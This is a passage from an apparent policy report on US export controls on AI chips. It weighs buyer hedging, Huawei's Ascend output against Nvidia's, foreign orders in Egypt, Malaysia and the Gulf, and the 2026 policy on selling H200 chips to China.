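Critics warn that these conditions encourage buyers to hedge by keeping other suppliers available in case Washington cuts them off. A buyer can hedge without ending its relationship with the United States. It might use American chips for its largest models, keep Chinese equipment in its phone networks and pay local engineers to design chips.

Hedging reduces future leverage even if the buyer accepts every condition today. In the earlier example, better alternatives might cut the advantage of an American chip from $10,000 to $4,000. Even before the first delivery, Washington could then withhold only $400 million of value, so the same $500 million demand would fail. How soon this happens depends partly on how many competitive chips China can export.

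Some conditions encourage hedging more than others. A buyer may dislike inspections, but it can understand why the seller wants them and can pass them by following the rules. It has more reason to look for other suppliers if the demands keep changing or are unrelated to the chips. The United States can limit hedging by publishing its conditions before a buyer starts to build and by keeping its side of the agreement.

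The other criticism is that investment terms put money before security. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, said the UAE had been a great partner on Iran but had not necessarily shown it could keep a data centre secure, according to The Jerusalem Post. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said the UAE's new status "smells like it could be an illegal pay-to-play scheme", because of financial ties between Trump and Sheikh Tahnoon, who chairs G42. In 2025 MGX, which Tahnoon also chairs, used a digital currency from a Trump family company for a $2 billion investment. The White House denies any conflict of interest, and these ties do not prove that money bought the decision.

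Investment in America can have some security value, because Washington could freeze the investor's American assets in a serious dispute. Matching data centres in America would also keep the Gulf projects from reducing the country's share of the world's computing power. These benefits are strongest if the buyer's government controls the investment and would suffer from losing it.

The investment terms put the Commerce Department in an awkward position, because it promotes American exports and announces the investments while one of its own bureaus judges whether the buyer is safe. An official who finds a serious security fault at a large Gulf data centre may have to recommend stopping a project that the president has already announced. The department could reduce the pressure on such officials by having outside assessors report on security before it negotiates investment, and by publishing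 a summary of their findings with each approval.

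## What restrictions cost in sales and market share

Buyers can hedge against American conditions only if another supplier has chips to sell. Nvidia and many US officials argue that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, is ready to supply them, and that a partner the United States refuses today may never return to American suppliers.

### Why a lost customer might stay lost

An AI chip is of little use without software that translates developers' programs into instructions it can run. Nvidia's software is CUDA, which developers have used for nearly two decades, and Huawei's is CANN. Suppose a ministry in Jakarta cannot get Nvidia's chips and buys Huawei's Ascend chips instead. Its engineers learn CANN and adapt their models to it. When the ministry wants more chips three years later, staying with Huawei will be cheaper than switching to Nvidia, even if the US now allows the sale.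 Adeli (2026), in *Egypt, the Newest Front in the US-China AI Race*, applies this reasoning to Egypt and notes that a chip supplier may also provide the cloud software, maintenance and next generation of hardware.

New customers also help a chipmaker improve its product. Epoch AI describes how leading AI companies push Nvidia's chips to their limits and expose faults, which Nvidia then fixes. Foreign buyers could do the same for Huawei, and their money would pay for better chips, so a customer lost to Huawei in 2026 could help make it a stronger rival in 2030.

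David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, argued along these lines in 2025 for selling widely to partners. Others extend the argument to China, including Huang, who has said that sales there would help keep the country dependent on US technology, according to The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026). Huang has an obvious interest in selling more chips, but there is a precedent for such dependence in the UAE, where phone companies kept their Huawei equipment despite American pressure.

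If the argument is right, the United States loses much more than the price of the chips when it refuses a sale. But the argument holds only if Huawei can supply the buyers that the United States turns away.

### What Huawei can make

By Epoch AI's median estimates, Huawei will produce about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and Nvidia will produce about 5.9 million chips. The gap in computing power is much wider, because the average Ascend chip has about 0.6 times the computing power of an H100 and the average Nvidia chip has nearly four times. Huawei's output equals 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's equals 23 million, so Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Even at the ends of Epoch AI's confidence intervals most favorable to Huawei, the figure is only 6%.

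*China's AI Chip Deficit* (2025), from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, had reached a similar estimate a year earlier. It projected that Huawei's output in 2026 would be less than 3% of Nvidia's under its middle assumptions and about 4% under very generous ones. The two estimates are not fully independent because they use some of the same industry data.

Chinese companies together delivered 1.65 million AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. That is about twice Epoch AI's figure for Huawei alone in 2025, but many of the other companies' chips are weaker. Alibaba's Zhenwu 810E is roughly comparable to the H20, the chip Nvidia cut down for China, but has less than a quarter of the H20's memory speed, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown silicon suppliers gain traction*. Doubling Huawei's share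 to account for every other Chinese maker still gives less than 8% of Nvidia's output.

The table compares Huawei's best chip with two of Nvidia's. The B300 is a slightly slower version of the chip in the GB300. Prices are approximate, and Epoch AI assumed the Ascend's price because Huawei has not published one.

| Chip | TPP | Memory speed (gigabytes per second) | Price | TPP per dollar | Memory speed per dollar |
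|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 950DT (2026) | 8,000 | 4,000 | $20,000 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Nvidia H100 (2022) | 15,832 | 3,350 | $30,000 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Nvidia B300 (2025) | 54,000 | 8,000 | $40,000 | 1.35 | 0.20 |

Huawei's newest chip does arithmetic about half as fast as a chip Nvidia began shipping in 2022. But it offers as much memory speed per dollar as the B300, as the last column shows, so a buyer who only wants to run trained models could find it good value.

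Training on Ascend chips is harder, mainly because of the software. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on them, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. This weakens the market argument in the short term, because Huawei's software, which might one day discourage buyers from leaving Huawei, now helps keep them with Nvidia. Buyers depend less on Nvidia if they download an open-weight model that someone else has already adapted to CANN, Huawei's software.

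Huawei's output depends heavily on high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory beside the processor. Epoch AI estimates that only about 240,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Another 750,000 use slower memory, and most of the rest depend on foreign memory that Chinese companies stockpiled before US controls in December 2024, plus smuggled memory. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

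### Who has bought Chinese chips abroad

*Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026) reported in August that Huawei had tried for more than a year to sell Ascend chips abroad without completing a deal. In 2025 it offered buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia a couple of thousand processors of its second-best model, because it could not make enough of the best one. A Malaysian deputy minister announced in May 2025 that the country would use 3,000 Ascend chips, but withdrew the remark within days. Huawei is also considering deploying the chips in Latin America, according to *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (Patrick, 2026).

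In 2026, Huawei offered the Egyptian government 2,008 chips for data centres that it would build within 12 months. The US State Department began assembling a rival offer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. Lee (2026) reports in *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* that Egypt announced a 200-megawatt, $1 billion data centre using Nvidia's technology soon after President Xi Jinping visited Cairo in September.

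Egypt is in Country Group D:4, so exporters need a licence to send AI chips there, but the licence requirement did not drive it to Huawei. The announced data centre is still some way from operating. One billion dollars would probably not pay for a building of that size, let alone the chips to fill it. Egypt may have welcomed Huawei's bid partly because it drew a better offer from Washington.

In September, Malaysia was leaning towards Huawei's chips for a 2-billion-ringgit project to give the country more control over its data, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026). Wang's *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* (2026) reported that Malaysia was evaluating the Ascend 910C but had not announced a supplier. Huawei might struggle to supply more of these chips in later years because they depend on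 the stockpile of foreign memory.

In late October the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, called Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, to ask for a role for American companies. Malaysia is now preparing two separate systems, one American and one Chinese, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia said to grant US request on AI project to counter China* (2026).

Malaysia favoured Huawei while its companies could still buy Nvidia's chips without a licence, and it made room for American technology in the weeks around the November rule. This order of events does not fit a simple account in which restrictions push buyers to China. Control over national data seems to have mattered more than access to chips. Even so, if the plan goes ahead, Huawei will have a government customer in a country that Washington wanted to reserve for American suppliers.

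### How many foreign orders China could fill

The table compares some real and possible orders with Huawei's estimated output for 2026. It assumes that the Gulf chips are GB300s, each equivalent to about 3.8 H100s, and that Malaysia spends its whole budget on Ascend 950DTs, so its figure is the most it could buy.

| Order | Chips | H100-equivalents | Share of Huawei's 2026 output |
|---|---|---|---|
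| Huawei's bid in Egypt | 2,008 Ascend | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Malaysia's project, if all spent on chips | 24,000 Ascend | 12,000 | 1.4% |
| Humain's approval of November 2025 | 35,000 GB300 | 133,000 | 15% |
| Qatar's agreement, through 2028 | 300,000 GB300 | 1.1 million | 129% |

If Huawei exported 5% of its output, it would have 44,000 H100-equivalents to sell. That would cover more than 40 orders the size of Egypt's, or a third of what the US government approved for Humain. Replacing Nvidia in Qatar would take all of Huawei's production for more than a year.

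Huawei also has customers waiting at home. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that the company's expected AI chip revenue of about $12 billion in 2026 depends on orders from companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and that Chinese factories can barely keep up. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that the November rule has worsened the shortage. Each Ascend chip sent to Cairo therefore leaves one fewer for Chinese developers. Beijing may accept that for a few thousand chips with diplomatic value, but it is unlikely to do so for hundreds of thousands.

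This could change by the end of the decade. Bernstein, an investment research firm, expects China's capacity to exceed its own demand by 2028, according to Forkast. Epoch AI is much less optimistic and estimates that Huawei would make only about 1 million H100-equivalents that year if it used only Chinese memory. The forecasts may partly measure different things, since a country can have a surplus of weak chips and a shortage of powerful ones. But under Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for memory, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, a tenth of which would be enough for an order the size of Qatar's.

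Huawei is also preparing to release details of a memory chip that could surpass those of Samsung and SK Hynix, according to The Star's *Huawei teases next-gen AI memory chip to take on Samsung, Hynix* (2026). The design will not help Huawei export at scale until a Chinese factory can mass-produce it, but progress in memory would be an early sign that such exports are possible.

### When every chip has a buyer

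Nvidia loses a sale to export restrictions only if no one else buys the chip, and for several years it has sold nearly everything it could make. While that is the case, restrictions change who gets the chips more than how many Nvidia sells. The US licence requirement on the H20 in April 2025 led Nvidia to write off $4.5 billion, and it lost most of its business in China that financial year. Its revenue still rose from about $130 billion to more than $200 billion, as chips that could not go to China went largely to American data centres.

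Critics of exports counter that while chips are scarce, each one sold abroad is one fewer for an American company, university or government laboratory. But the amounts for partners are fairly small. The 70,000 chips approved for G42 and Humain in 2025 equal about 1.2% of the number Nvidia will make in 2026. Qatar's 300,000 equal about 5%, spread over more than one year. Many chips in the Gulf will also belong to American companies, which have decided the chips are more useful there.

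The scarcity argument also assumes that American data centres are short of chips. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that the company's main problem was finding enough powered buildings to put its chips in. An unused chip in a Virginia warehouse does less for American AI than one running in Abu Dhabi. The argument is stronger for universities and start-ups, which often need only a few hundred chips but cannot outbid the largest companies.

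The GAIN AI Act, which Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, backed in 2025, would have written the scarcity argument into law. A seller that wanted an export licence would have had to certify that:

- American buyers had been able to buy the chips first;
- it had no backlog of American orders, and the export would not cause one;
- the foreign buyer was not getting better terms than American customers.

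The Senate's version was aimed mainly at China and other countries under US arms embargoes, so it would have had little direct effect on allies. Microsoft, which would have been among the first customers served, supported it. Nvidia opposed it, saying the company did not deprive American customers to serve foreign ones. The Senate included the act in its annual defence bill in October 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final version that December. A month later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) included a similar test in its new policy on sales to China.

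### Malaysia after the November rule

Partners bear costs that do not appear in Nvidia's accounts. Malaysia approved 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*. It covered 86 projects and made up 35.2% of all investment the country approved in that period. Companies have not yet spent much of it, so a change in the rules can still stop projects.

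The first effects went beyond what the rule required. In late November Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in *Less than a week after Jensen Huang joining back as CEO* (2026). Dell and Super Micro told buyers there that Nvidia would block their orders. Nobody knew how long the halt would last. The rule lets exporters apply for licences, but that doesn't help a buyer whose supplier will not ship. Such a halt also hurts hospitals and banks with no Chinese customers.

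Lenders became cautious too. Samuel Tan, who runs a property consultancy in Malaysia, told Mustaffa that capital "has not fled the market, but has become more selective". Projects that depend on Chinese customers, or have no clear way to comply with the US rules, could have trouble raising money. Nanos and colleagues also describe suppliers and investors holding back on anything related to China.

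A Shanghai-based source who had managed a Malaysian data-centre project went further, saying that up to half of the signed future capacity in Southeast Asia might never be built. The source said operators had reserved large amounts of electricity to lock in the price and had set aside half of that capacity for Chinese clients. This is one person's estimate, made a few days after the rule took effect, and some of the reservations were speculative anyway.

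BIS intended part of this damage. If the rule works, operators of data centres meant for Chinese AI companies will lose those customers. The avoidable cost falls on operators with other customers, and it will grow if BIS is slow to issue licences. BIS could reduce it by approving straightforward applications within weeks and telling suppliers clearly which orders may go ahead.

Some investment may move to other countries. The Gulf's technology companies could gain from the uncertainty, according to *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (Essaid, 2026). That would hurt Malaysia but not Nvidia, whose chips the Gulf data centres would use.

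### Selling to China while restricting partners

Malaysian officials can also point out that the United States has been willing to sell AI chips to China itself. Under the January 2026 policy, a chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its total memory speed is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. President Trump said the US government would take 25% of the revenue.

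The seller must certify that the exports will not delay any American order or take factory capacity from chips for American users. An independent laboratory located and headquartered in the United States, with no financial interest in the deal, must test a sample from each shipment. The table compares the published terms for two buyers, neither of which is on a US blacklist.

| Question | Company in Shenzhen | Malaysian-owned company in Johor |
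|---|---|---|
| Is a licence needed for an H200? | Yes, with case-by-case review | Yes, with no presumption announced |
| Must American orders come first? | Yes | No published requirement |
| Is there a limit on volume? | Half of US sales of that chip | No fixed limit |
| Must a US laboratory test the chips? | Yes | No published requirement |
| Can the buyer get newer chips, such as the GB300? | Presumption of denial | Possible with a licence |

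The Malaysian buyer has better terms on paper than the Chinese buyer, mainly because it can ask for the newest chips, but the Chinese buyer's terms are clearer.

In the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Kessler defends the policy by arguing that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Chinese developers would keep using CUDA, Huawei would lose some revenue, and the United States would still withhold its best chips. An open sale should also arguably be treated differently from a hidden one, because BIS knows what it has licensed to a named company in Shenzhen but may not know who is using chips in Johor.

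The Council on Foreign Relations argued before the policy took effect that it would give up the main American advantage. If Nvidia sold 3 million H200s to China in 2026, the country would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Chinese companies could build some of the world's largest data centres and might start to compete with American companies abroad. The think tank had found no large AI data centre outside China that a Chinese company both owned and ran.

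The volume limit rules out selling 3 million H200s to China, because Nvidia would have to ship 6 million to American customers, more than the total number of chips of all types that Epoch AI expects it to make in 2026. But even 300,000 would add the equivalent of about a third of Huawei's output, so the criticism still applies at a smaller scale.

China bought few H200s. Several months passed before Chinese companies could order them, and then only for certain institutions and uses. Demand moved to Huawei while shipments stalled, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026*. In May, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang said the company had "largely conceded" the Chinese market to Huawei, Forkast reports.

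Washington offered China the chips, but Beijing wanted a domestic industry and limited purchases. This is the best available test of the market argument, and the result counts against it. Nvidia's supporters can reply, with some truth, that earlier American controls gave Beijing a reason to limit purchases, but the offer came too late to undo that. It also made the American position harder to explain to partners. A government that has to turn away Chinese customers for US security will ask why Nvidia may sell to the same companies directly.

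### Which buyers would switch

The buyers most likely to choose Huawei are governments that want a few thousand chips to run existing models on their own data. They can accept slower chips, Huawei can supply that many, and some already depend on the company for their phone networks. Huawei's offer of a finished data centre within a year also appeals to those that expect a long wait for an American licence. But Egypt chose Nvidia and Malaysia plans to use both, so many such governments will probably split their orders between the two companies.

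Chinese-owned companies abroad are another natural market for Ascend chips. US rules leave them few ways to buy or rent American chips outside China, and they have engineers in China who already work with Ascend chips. Limited supply holds them back, because a chip they install in Brazil or Malaysia is one they cannot use in China.

Large cloud companies are unlikely to switch to Huawei's chips, because their customers expect CUDA and the companies need tens of thousands of chips at once. Developers training leading models have the same needs, and the Gulf's AI companies have built their plans around American partners. Buyers in Japan, Poland or France have little reason to consider switching, since US chips need no licence for those destinations. BIS also warned in 2025 that using certain Ascend chips could break US law, which is a serious risk for any company that does business in America.

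A private operator in Johor that cannot get a licence is more likely to delay its project or rent the building to an American company than to order 20,000 Huawei Ascend chips. The United States would then keep its market share, but the operator would lose the business. If Huawei has chips to spare in 2030, the operator will have a real alternative, and a long wait for a US licence will have made that alternative more attractive.
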